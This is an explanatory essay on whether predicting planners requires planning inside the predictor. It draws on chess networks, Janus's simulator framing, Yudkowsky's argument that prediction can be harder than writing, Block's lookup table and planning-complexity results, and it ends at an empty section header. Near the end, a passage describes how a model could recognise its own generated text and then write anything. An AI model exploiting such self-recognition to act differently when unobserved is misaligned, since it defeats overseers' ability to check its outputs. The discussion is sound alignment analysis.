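# Whether accurately predicting agents requires agent-like computation inside the predictor

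## Predictors, agents and planning

A *predictor* is a system that outputs a probability distribution over what comes next, and people train or judge it by how well that distribution fits what happens. An *agent* is a system that selects actions for their expected effect on a goal. Much of what people want to predict comes from agents, such as a chess player's moves, a driver's route, or a writer's next sentence. Agents often plan, which raises two questions for AI research and the study of the mind. Does a system that accurately predicts a planner have to do some planning itself, and if so, does that make it an agent too?

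Suppose a network receives a chess position and must give every legal move a probability, according to how likely a strong player is to choose it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A strong player finds this, so an accurate predictor puts most of its probability on the knight move. But that move gives away a piece, and it is good only because of the rook move that follows Black's reply.

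The network can't rely much on memorized positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on positions from 10 million online chess games, and only 1.33% of its 10,000 test puzzles began from a position in the training set. For the rest, the network must use general patterns (for example, that a certain kind of knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook is in position), some calculation of what follows, or both.

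### Playing a move and predicting one

The strong player in this example is the *modelled agent*, meaning the person, program or character whose behaviour the predictor must predict. The modelled agent can also be a chess engine such as Stockfish, one of the leading engines. Stockfish searches a tree of possible continuations and plays the move that scores best for its own side, which makes it an agent in the sense used here.

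Predicting a chess player's moves differs from playing well, because the accurate prediction for a weak player is often a bad move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built Maia, a network that learned from human games to predict the move a human is likely to make. It uses no tree search. They trained nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to the 1900s, and each version was most accurate for players rated near the band it had learned from. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that takes the players' skill as an input.

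*Planning* means choosing present steps by computing what they lead to, relative to a goal. In the puzzle, a planner picks the knight move because it leads to mate. *Look-ahead*, the minimum that planning requires, means representing future steps along at least one line and using them in the present choice. A network looks ahead if it represents the rook's arrival on h4 and rates the knight move higher because of it. *Search* is look-ahead that compares several alternative lines, so a searcher would also follow up a quieter knight move or an immediate rook move and find that neither wins. Evidence of look-ahead therefore doesn't establish search. Jenner and colleagues reported look-ahead inside the network of the engine Leela Chess Zero. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), later offered evidence that the network considers more than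 one branch.

A predictor may also produce a planner's answers without following the planner's steps. *Amortized planning* means producing those answers directly from learned patterns, with the heavy computation done during training. Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate about 15 billion moves, which would take a single process about 8,864 days, and trained networks to predict the evaluations. During play, the networks chose the move with the highest predicted value. Without explicit search, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It did not fully match Stockfish, solving 95.4% of the test puzzles compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at the setting used to produce the training data.

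"No explicit search" describes only the program around the network. Between input and output, the network's own layers might match patterns, or they might carry out *latent planning*, which is planning in the hidden activations that never appears in the output. The network's playing strength of 2895 is compatible with either.

### What the training asks for

Predictors are usually trained to minimize *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the strong player moves the knight to g6, a network that gave the move a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6 (using natural logarithms).

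That penalty does not refer to winning or prescribe a method. Scott Alexander makes the second point about language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten). Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training a network on prediction does not determine what it computes inside. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training objective that a predictor holds only surface statistics, but it does not support the inference that the predictor plans.

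A language model predicts text by assigning probabilities to the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens so far, written $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$. A program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again. The same loop with a move predictor produces a complete new game. Ordinary predictive training has no such loop, because the text already exists and the model's prediction of one token doesn't affect which token comes next.

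### Encoding, computing and pursuing

Saying that a predictor "contains" an agent could mean that it encodes the modelled agent's goal, that it computes a plan for reaching that goal, or that it pursues the goal itself. The chess case shows how each of these can be true without the next.

A *goal representation* is an internal state that encodes what an agent is trying to bring about. Ordinary chess is a poor setting for finding one, because nearly everyone is trying to win, and tracking a goal that rarely varies would do little to improve a network's predictions. A better example is a game in which White leads a tournament and needs only a draw, and the network also receives the moves played so far. Its activations might come to distinguish players who want a draw from players who want a win. The network could do this by *inverse planning*, which means inferring which goals and beliefs would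 make the observed moves sensible plans, or by correlation alone. Either way, the state might then raise the predicted probability of piece exchanges merely because players seeking draws in the training games exchanged pieces. Such a network encodes White's goal but need not compute any consequences of the move it predicts.

Suppose the network represents the full line in the puzzle, from the knight sacrifice to the rook's mate, and uses it to predict White's move. If White is a grandmaster, the line raises the probability of the knight move. If White is a beginner, the same line may indicate that the move is too hard to find, and most of the probability goes to a more obvious move. The network has computed White's winning plan in both cases, but in the second it predicts that White will probably not follow it. Given a position with Black to move, the same weights can work out a plan for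 Black. This is *offline planning*, which means running a planner on someone else's goal, or on a pretended one, and using the result to predict rather than to control one's own actions. Even in a network built to play, an internal line need not decide the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in Leela.

A network that pursued White's victory would instead choose its outputs for their effect on whether White wins. If somebody were playing its top-ranked moves for White, it would rank the winning knight move first even when predicting a beginner who was unlikely to play it, which would increase its log loss. When the modelled player is a grandmaster, the likeliest move and the winning move are the same, so strong players are the worst test case for distinguishing a network that predicts White's moves from one that pursues White's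 victory.

### From chess moves to text

In 2022 two works applied this way of thinking to language models. One of them, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), starts from the fact that people write text with beliefs, desires and intentions that the model does not observe. Andreas claimed that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of these states while predicting the next word, and that these representations causally influence the prediction.

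A toy experiment illustrated both claims. Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. One type of author believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small recurrent network learned to predict 10,000 such articles without being told who wrote them. A linear model recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time. Andreas argued that the network as a whole was not an agent, because its beliefs changed from one sample to the next.

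The imaginary authors had beliefs but no goals to plan for, so the experiment provides evidence about encoding and the use of what is encoded, but not about planning. Andreas was doubtful about planning because standard planning algorithms often need branching search and unbounded computation, which a network of fixed depth cannot in general approximate.

The other work, *Simulators* (2022), is an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. It proposed calling a model like GPT a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student who fails an exam but aren't themselves judged by the result. By the same reasoning, a scheming villain in generated text has goals that the network lacks, because the network would as readily continue the story for the villain's enemy or end the scene. Janus generalized this as the *prediction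 orthogonality thesis*, which says that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective. In the terms used above, the characters pursue goals, while the network encodes those goals and perhaps computes plans for them.

Janus's supporting argument is that predictive training does not reward outputs for their consequences, because it scores each guess directly and never samples the model's output to see what follows from it. This argument is about what training favours and doesn't establish that the trained network ends up with prediction as its objective. Janus made the description conditional on that and listed the question among the open problems. The essay appeared just before ChatGPT, when, as Astral Codex Ten recalls, a model told to write a poem about trees was liable to bungle it because it only continued text. Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that predicting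 what people write can be harder than writing it.

Developers now also train assistants with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on the scores its own sampled outputs receive. Results about pure predictors therefore do not necessarily apply to these assistants.

### Probes, patching and steering

Researchers study what a particular network does by examining its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute from an input. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a piece of information from the activations, such as the square where the rook will land after Black's reply. *Activation patching* replaces some of the activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying an activation from the first run into the second moves the answer from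 Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the place. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as one that separates players seeking a draw from players who want to win, to see how the output changes.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that this does not show the network uses the information, because later layers may ignore what an earlier layer holds. The probe may also have found something that merely correlates with its target or, if it is complex enough, may have computed the information itself. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and check how much better the probe trained on the real labels performs. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be in a form the probe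 cannot read.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations, but what it shows depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments. Copying activations from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour. Copying them from the normal run into the altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Jenner and colleagues ran the first kind on Leela. They changed a small detail of a chess puzzle, copied the activations at one square into the run on the original puzzle, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. A large effect at the square h4 is stronger evidence that the network computes a plan than a probe that can decode h4 from the activations.

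Steering shows that a direction gives some control over the output in the conditions tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a direction can support an accurate probe but fail to steer reliably, and that a successful intervention does not identify a unique mechanism behind a behaviour.

Pursuit of a goal is harder to test with any of these tools. Suppose strengthening the draw-seeking direction makes the chess network favour exchanges. Both a cautious player and a good model of one would respond that way. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a position where accurate prediction and the goal require different outputs, such as the one where the beginner is about to miss the mate.

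## The argument that predicting planners requires planning

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some behaviour depends on the result of a plan.
2. Predicting that behaviour well requires the result.
3. A predictor cannot have the result without computing it.
4. Therefore, a predictor that predicts the behaviour well must plan.

The grandmaster in the chess puzzle plays the knight to g6 because it leads to mate, so premise 1 is true of that move. Premise 2 depends on what counts as predicting well. A predictor with no information about where the sacrifice leads might still give it a 10% probability, because strong players sometimes sacrifice knights. To reach 90%, it needs a way to distinguish this sacrifice from the many that lose a piece for nothing. Premise 3 is that only calculation can provide one, and it is the easiest premise to attack.

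Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the predictor plans offline, not that it pursues the modelled agent's goal.

### Yudkowsky's version

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) defends something close to premises 2 and 3, although it never mentions planning. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it, in response to the view that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. In another, someone making up random words can say "mongo" or any other noise, but a mind that gave "mongo" a probability of 20% in advance would need to know a great deal about the speaker. Similarly, people make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires a detailed model of that person.

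His point about time bears most directly on planning. People write some texts over hours or days, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in a fixed number of serial steps, which Yudkowsky put at roughly 200. A person can spend an hour writing a rap battle and choose a line because it sets up a rhyme. To predict that line well, the model needs the results of that hour's work almost at once. Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs' training task is harder than being a human and called this "naked mathematical truth".

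He wrote that because the prediction task is harder than being human and also different from it, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. He compared this with predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which is not mainly a matter of behaving like flint. The essay therefore gives more support to the claim that good prediction takes a lot of computation about the writer than to the claim that the model reruns the writer's own planning.

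### The difficulty of a task and what a model learns

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction was little evidence about models that are nowhere near perfect. He compared this to a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a trained player that wins 33% of its games has done no better than chance. The argument about planning likewise starts from a predictor that predicts planners *well*, and a demanding training task doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

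Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison with humans. He argued that human brains also work to minimize errors in predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all the text on the internet. (Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel using predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input.) Kulveit said the real differences between people and GPTs are their data, architecture and resource limits, though both have to use their limited computation where it reduces error most.

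Kulveit's reply gives a more useful account of when a predictor would copy the process behind a behaviour. It divides human errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produced it. Predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers, so a bounded predictor would do better to spread its probability over the possible errors and not spend more computation on it. Plans resemble systematic errors because they follow from the position and the goal. The reply therefore allows for a predictor that plans, provided that planning is the most efficient way to reduce its loss.

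Yudkowsky later affirmed a milder reading of his claim in the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. On this reading, the prediction task leaves room for improvement beyond human performance, as do chess and calculating digits of pi. That is enough to rebut the idea that human text limits a network to human ability, but it doesn't show what a network at any particular level of accuracy is computing.

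Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *via* predicting it, a question that affects premise 3. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict a human reasoning step by step about the outcome. In the second case, the model may reach a good answer by copying useful steps that people write down. Similarly, when a writer sets out a plan before acting on it, the model can predict the action by reading the plan in its input, and it had to supply only one small step at each earlier token. Text that shows people's deliberation therefore puts less pressure on a model to plan in its hidden activations than text that shows only their decisions.

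Other commenters disagreed about how far a predictor of human chess players would have to see. One, titotal, argued that even a very advanced GPT trained only on human games would learn to play human chess, and that Stockfish would crush it. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the record of a game names the winner before it lists the moves, the probability of a move $m$ given that White wins, $W$, is

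$$p(m \mid W) = \frac{p(m)\,p(W \mid m)}{p(W)}.$$

Suppose players choose two moves equally often, and White wins 80% of the time after the first and 40% after the second. Given that White won, the probability that the first move was played is two thirds, and the probability for the second is one third. The prediction then depends on what each move leads to, even if the players chose at random. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when told that its side wins. titotal replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games. Bayes' rule does not settle the disagreement, because a network might estimate $p(W \mid m)$, the probability that White wins after move $m$, either by looking ahead or from patterns.

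### Block's lookup table

An imaginary predictor that never makes a mistake and computes almost nothing can help test whether accurate prediction strictly requires planning. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine for conversation. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In it, Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way. Block judged that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can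 hold a sensible conversation on any subject.

A chess predictor could work in the same way. Its table would list the correct next-move probabilities for every combination of player rating and move sequence, up to some maximum length. For the puzzle, it would look up the entry and output a high probability for the knight move. Nothing in this process represents Black's reply or the rook's arrival on h4. Premise 3 is therefore false as a claim of strict necessity, because a predictor can retrieve the stored result of a plan.

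A defender of the premise might answer that somebody had to plan to fill in the chess table, but that planning took place outside the predictor. Block similarly agreed that his machine's apparent intelligence belonged to its programmers, but he added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute does not affect premise 3, because whether a system plans depends by definition on how it reaches its answer.

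The example's weakness is its size. Block started from an estimate that there are $10^{30}$ grammatical 20-word English sentences and arbitrarily assumed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This did not trouble Block, who needed only a logically possible machine to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence, but it matters a great deal for real predictors. A network with a trillion ($10^{12}$) parameters cannot store an answer for every conversation. Block suggested savings, such as a vocabulary of 850 words or a small table supplemented by verbal tricks, but he conceded that they only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

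A predictor's limited size can therefore be evidence of how it works. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates that a table of $N$ inputs and $N$ outputs, all different from one another, takes at least $2N\log_2(2N)$ bits, even with the best possible compression of its entries. A million such pairs need about 42 million bits, so a shorter program that gets all of them right is not a pure table. A program that calculates the answers can be shorter because its length does not grow with the number of inputs tested.

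The predictor might still be partly a lookup table. In the comments under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, readers discussed programs that simplify the input and then look up the answer, such as one that reduces a number to its last digit and finds the square of that digit in a list of ten. One commenter said that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup.

A stronger mathematical result has the same limit. *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* considers simple finite-state machines that must achieve goals in ever larger environments. A table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on a default action, so a machine whose performance keeps growing faster than that of any fixed action must contain at least two loops that each send infinitely many inputs to the same action. These loops exploit patterns among the inputs, but according to the post they are far from enough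 to make the machine an agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* treats the general question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure as one that still needs a precise statement. Ruling out a table shows that a predictor exploits some regularity, but it could do so by calculating consequences or by applying a good rule of thumb.

### Memorization and amortized planning

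Real predictors can avoid planning without storing every possible case. Many chess games share their opening moves, so a predictor can learn how often players choose each continuation without representing why they choose it. A language model can likewise reproduce a famous proof or battle plan that appears many times in its training text. Such memorization works for common cases but doesn't help with new ones.

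In amortized planning, the patterns that a network learns from a planner's answers can also work on new positions, as they did for the networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations. This is a more realistic counterexample to premise 3 than Block's table. Another system computed the results of plans for the training positions, and the predictor learned a shortcut from positions to results.

The shortcut counts as planning only if it represents future steps and uses them to choose the move. Two networks might both give the knight sacrifice a probability of 90%. The first has learned that this sacrifice tends to work when the rook can reach the h-file and the king has no escape. The second represents Black's capture, then the rook on h4, and raises the probability of the knight move because of them. Only the second network plans. The first network's answer carries information about the future,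 as does a learned estimate of White's chance of winning, but neither contains a future step, even if extensive planning produced the training data.

In practice a network can be a mix of the two. It might recognize the first two moves of a combination from a pattern and calculate only the third, as human players often do. Such a network is partly amortized but still plans, because it represents a future step and uses it. The two kinds of network should also behave differently when familiar features stop going with familiar outcomes, for example if an unusual piece on the far side of the board guards h4. A network relying on a pattern that doesn't include that piece will still output the sacrifice. However, more training can add the exception to the pattern, which limits this test.

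### How much pressure training applies

Since a predictor could get by on patterns, the argument needs an estimate of how much it would gain by doing better. Suppose a planner has 8 moves and picks the best with probability 0.9 and each of the other seven with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014. A predictor that cannot identify the best move can do no better than give each move a probability of one eighth. Measured in bits, which means taking logarithms to base 2, its log loss is $\log_2 8 = 3$ per move. A predictor that identifies the best move and matches the planner's probabilities has an average loss of

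$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 \;-\; 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{7} \;\approx\; 0.137 + 0.613 \;=\; 0.75 \text{ bits}.$$

The gain is 2.25 bits per decision. In a dataset made up only of chess moves, with one token per move, training could offer that gain at almost every token. Such decisions are much rarer in general text. If they account for one token in 1,000, the gain averages 0.00225 bits per token, which would reduce a total loss of 2 bits per token by about 0.1%.

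A predictor can also get much of the gain from patterns, without planning. Suppose it uses rules of thumb to narrow the 8 moves to two, one of which is always the best. It gives each of the two a probability of about 0.457, and its average loss falls to 1.56 bits, a gain of 1.44 of the available 2.25 bits. Calculating which of the two moves is better would save only the remaining 0.81 bits per decision, or 0.00081 bits per token in the general text.

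Identifying the best move improves prediction less when the modelled agent is weaker, because the best move is less informative about what the agent will do. If a weaker player picks the best move with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.1, a predictor that identifies the best move has an average loss of 2.85 bits. That is only 0.15 bits better than a predictor that assigns every move equal probability, about a fifteenth of the gain with the stronger planner.

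A small average gain can still make a large difference to behaviour. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a response to Janus's essay, describes adding a meaningless marker to a language model's vocabulary and giving it a 1% chance of appearing at each token. This adds only about 0.0145 bits per token to the loss, but a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the marker with probability 0.99996, and the model can write anything after the marker without affecting the loss further. The added loss is more than six times the reduction that planning achieves in the example. Average loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a model plans, because two models with nearly equal losses could differ completely on the rare tokens where planning helps.

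The size of the gain also doesn't show that training will achieve it. A network can gain the 2.25 bits by any method that identifies the best move, but only if training can find such a method and fit it into the available layers. In Christiano's encrypted game, the player keeps guessing despite the large reward for breaking the code. A small network may likewise be unable to learn deep planning, though it can still make many easier improvements in predicting ordinary words.

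Premise 3 holds in a weaker form. When decisions are too varied to memorize and patterns leave too much error, computing what the moves lead to may be the most efficient way for a predictor of limited size to make accurate predictions. Training then favors planning, especially when the data contain many choices by competent planners without their written reasoning, and when the accuracy demanded is higher than patterns can deliver. Increasing the predictor's size can make planning more or less likely, because a larger network has more capacity both to plan and to store answers that make planning unnecessary.

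## How hard it is to predict an optimizer compared with optimizing

The computation needed to predict an agent accurately depends on the agent, and the clearest result from complexity theory is for an agent that always chooses optimally. Suppose a predictor outputs, for any chess position, the probability that a perfect player would choose each legal move. Anyone who has this predictor can play perfectly by entering the position and making the most probable move. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction* because it turns a method for one task (prediction) into a method for another (optimal play) with almost no extra computation. Exact prediction from the same information is therefore at least as hard as optimal choice.

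A perfect player may choose at random among equally good moves, but predicting its move probabilities still identifies optimal moves, because every move with a positive probability is optimal. Conversely, someone who can find the optimal moves can predict the perfect player, except for how it breaks ties.

Copying a predictor's top-ranked move can work even if the predictions are inexact. Suppose each position has a single best move. If the predictor's log loss on that move is below 1 bit, it gave the move a probability above one half, so its top-ranked move is the best one. A low average loss guarantees less. If the average is 0.1 bits, the loss can reach 1 bit in at most a tenth of positions, so copying finds the best move in at least 90% of positions. That may still be poor chess, because a single error can give up a winning position. Even a copier that is right 99% of the time plays 40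 moves without an error in only about two games out of three, if errors are independent.

### What optimal choice costs

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. A method counts as efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

STRIPS, a standard formalism for planning, describes the world as a list of conditions that are true or false, such as "the door is open" or "the robot holds the key". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and postconditions, which the action makes true or false. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that just deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete.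 PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

The first part of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. With 30 conditions there are about a billion possible states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them, so writing it down could take a huge amount of memory. Bylander's method avoids this. To find out whether the goal is reachable in $N$ steps, it tries every possible state as a midpoint and checks each half of the route the same way. Each halving adds only one state to store, so about 30 levels are enough, although the running time is enormous. The second part shows that STRIPS actions can imitate, step by step, any computer with polynomial memory, so a planning problem can encode any question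 such a computer could answer.

This hardness also applies to predicting a single step. Suppose an ideal planner outputs either its first action or a report that no plan exists. A predictor that always gets this output right can decide whether a plan exists.

Planning can remain hard even when the actions are severely restricted. Bylander showed that it is still PSPACE-complete when each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. With one of each, it is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, treat the exact difficulty of that case as an open question.

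Almost all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems require more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein (1981) generalized chess to $n \times n$ boards, without the rule that ends a game as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. They showed that deciding whether White can force a win is *EXPTIME-complete*, which provably rules out any polynomial-time method. Predicting a single decision can again be just as hard. Suppose a perfect player accepts a draw offer unless she can force a win. A predictor that always foresaw her answer would also be determining whether she can force a win, which is the EXPTIME-complete problem.

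These theorems describe how hard the worst cases become as problems grow without limit. Ordinary chess has one board size and finitely many positions, so a large enough table could list a best move for every position. The theorems therefore don't establish a minimum amount of computation for predicting moves on an 8 × 8 board.

### Hard problems and search

The theorems bound the amount of computation but not its form, so they also don't establish that a predictor has to search. Bylander points out that his results hold whether a planner is deliberative, reactive, hierarchical or based on past cases. The bounds apply to any method that solves the hard cases, including one that never represents a future action.

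The number of possible continuations is also a poor guide to difficulty. Fraenkel illustrates this with nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from heaps. Even a moderately large game of nim can have more possible moves than chess, yet it has an easy winning strategy. In the version where whoever takes the last object wins, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and checks whether each column contains an even number of 1s. If any column has an odd number, the player can win by making a move that leaves every column even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single 1, and the only winning move reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which gives 001, 100 and 101.

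A predictor that applies this rule predicts a perfect nim player's move without representing any later position. Someone who knew only that the player's moves were optimal and that the game had a vast number of possible continuations might wrongly conclude that the predictor had searched through them.

How hard an agent is to predict also depends on what it optimizes. In the blocks world, a textbook planning domain, a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks. It can always do this by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, and a planner that uses this method is easy to predict. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Bylander reports from earlier work, so a planner that always takes the shortest plan is much harder to predict, even though both planners achieve the same goal.

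### Predicting only whether a solver succeeds

A predictor might seem to avoid the cost by forecasting the result and leaving out the steps. For an ideal solver, even a yes-or-no forecast can be as hard as finding the solution. Consider the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3),$$

where each variable is true or false, $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". A solver succeeds if it finds values that make all three brackets true. The predictor never reveals any values. It answers only the question "will the solver succeed?", and the person using it can change the formula between questions.

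1. For the original formula, the predictor answers yes, so a solution exists.
2. The user sets $x_1$ to false. What remains is $x_2 \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$, and the predictor answers yes, so the user keeps this value.
3. The user sets $x_2$ to false. The first bracket is now false, and the predictor answers no, so $x_2$ must be true.
4. The user sets $x_3$ to false. The last bracket is now false, and the predictor answers no, so $x_3$ must be true.

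The four answers give a solution in which $x_1$ is false and the other two variables are true. A formula with $n$ variables takes at most $n+1$ questions. This formula is easy to solve without a predictor because every bracket contains only two terms. With three terms per bracket, the problem becomes NP-complete, but the same procedure still works. An efficient predictor of whether an ideal solver succeeds would therefore let us solve every such formula efficiently.

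The procedure needs correct answers about each formula, including the simplified ones the user creates by fixing variables. A forecaster who knows only that 90% of the formulas in a collection have solutions can give each one a probability of 90%. The average loss is then 0.47 bits, less than half the loss from guessing at even odds, but these forecasts are useless for finding a solution because they never change when the user fixes a variable.

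### Why prediction can be cheaper

Yudkowsky's essay "Belief in Intelligence" (2008) describes a forecast that takes little computation. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays chess too poorly to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would make the same guess about either player's move. He still confidently expects Kasparov to win because he believes Kasparov is the better player, but that belief doesn't let him work out the moves that lead to the win.

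Yudkowsky later called the uncertainty about the moves *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of depicting characters smarter than their author. It follows from the reduction, since an observer who could predict exactly where Kasparov would move could play as well as he does. The reduction does not apply to predicting his victory, because that prediction rests on his record. The forecast is accurate on average over many games, but it would do badly on positions chosen so that Kasparov wins only half of them.

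The reduction also assumes that the modelled agent is optimal, which people are not. If an agent runs a known procedure for $T$ steps, a predictor that has the agent's inputs and any random choices can predict it in roughly $T$ steps by running the same procedure. When that procedure is a planner, the predictor is doing offline planning. Predicting a player who thinks for five seconds therefore doesn't require the exponential time that perfect $n \times n$ chess does. Predicting a beginner who captures any undefended piece takes even less computation.

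There may be no shortcut for predicting an agent with limited computing power. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result in complexity theory, implies that some problems solvable in $T$ steps can't be solved by any program in substantially fewer. It doesn't show that human planning is one of these problems. Much of what people do when they plan may be predictable with less computation, just as optimal moves in nim can be calculated without searching through possible games.

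Typical cases are often easier than the worst ones. Bylander acknowledges that heuristics, which solve most but not all instances efficiently, are a valid approach when partial or approximate solutions are acceptable. Human text mostly contains problems that some human managed to solve, so it leaves out most of the cases that make planning intractable. Under log loss, a predictor of that text can also spread its probability across several answers to the hard cases that remain.

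Amortized planning also reduces the compute needed for prediction, but there are probably limits to what computation stored during training can achieve. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if NP-complete problems could be solved efficiently with a polynomial amount of stored advice for each input size, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of seemingly harder problem classes, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does. Training can reduce the compute needed for typical planning problems, but a network of reasonable size probably can't solve every case efficiently.

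Prediction becomes easier as a plan unfolds. Before the knight sacrifice in the chess puzzle, a predictor that calculates has to look ahead through Black's capture to the rook's mate. After the sacrifice and the capture, it only has to check for an immediate mate. A predictor that receives complete games is tested at every stage of each plan, and only some of those stages require calculating several moves ahead.

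### Why prediction can be harder than acting

Sometimes the predictor has a harder task than the agent. An agent knows its own goal, while a predictor may have to plan for several possible goals and weight each plan by how well its goal explains the agent's earlier behaviour. The agent may also have information that the predictor lacks.

The gap can be even larger when text gives a result before the steps that produced it. Whoever made Yudkowsky's list of products of primes could pick two primes and multiply them, but the predictor gets the product first and has to find the factors. Multiplying two 10-digit primes by hand takes about 100 single-digit multiplications. Finding the factors by trying every prime in turn could take more than 400 million divisions. Better methods exist, but no published method for ordinary computers factors large numbers in polynomial time, and nobody has proved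 that such a method is impossible.

When a line lists a number followed by its two prime factors, nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the first factor. In the line "8,633, 89, 97", the system has to factor 8,633 to predict 89, but it can then get 97 with a single division. If the line began with the two primes, the system would only have to multiply them to predict the product. The same numbers can therefore take very different amounts of computation to predict, depending on their order.

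There are about 404 million 10-digit primes, so a predictor that can't factor loses up to 29 bits on each line. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT obviously wouldn't manage to factor the products of large primes. A commenter on his essay observed that the web surely contains worked examples of RSA keys, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, so a perfect predictor of existing text would have to break them.

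*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* uses a similar case to separate prediction from generation. In this case, every document begins with a 30-token cryptographic hash (a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse) of the next 30 tokens, which are random. A model can easily check whether a finished document is consistent, but it can't produce the right text after a given hash. The two parts of any document it generates will almost certainly not match, so the model could recognize its own output. It could then write anything, as in the post's example of the meaningless marker, but here its loss on real documents doesn't rise at all.

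### What a transformer can compute per token

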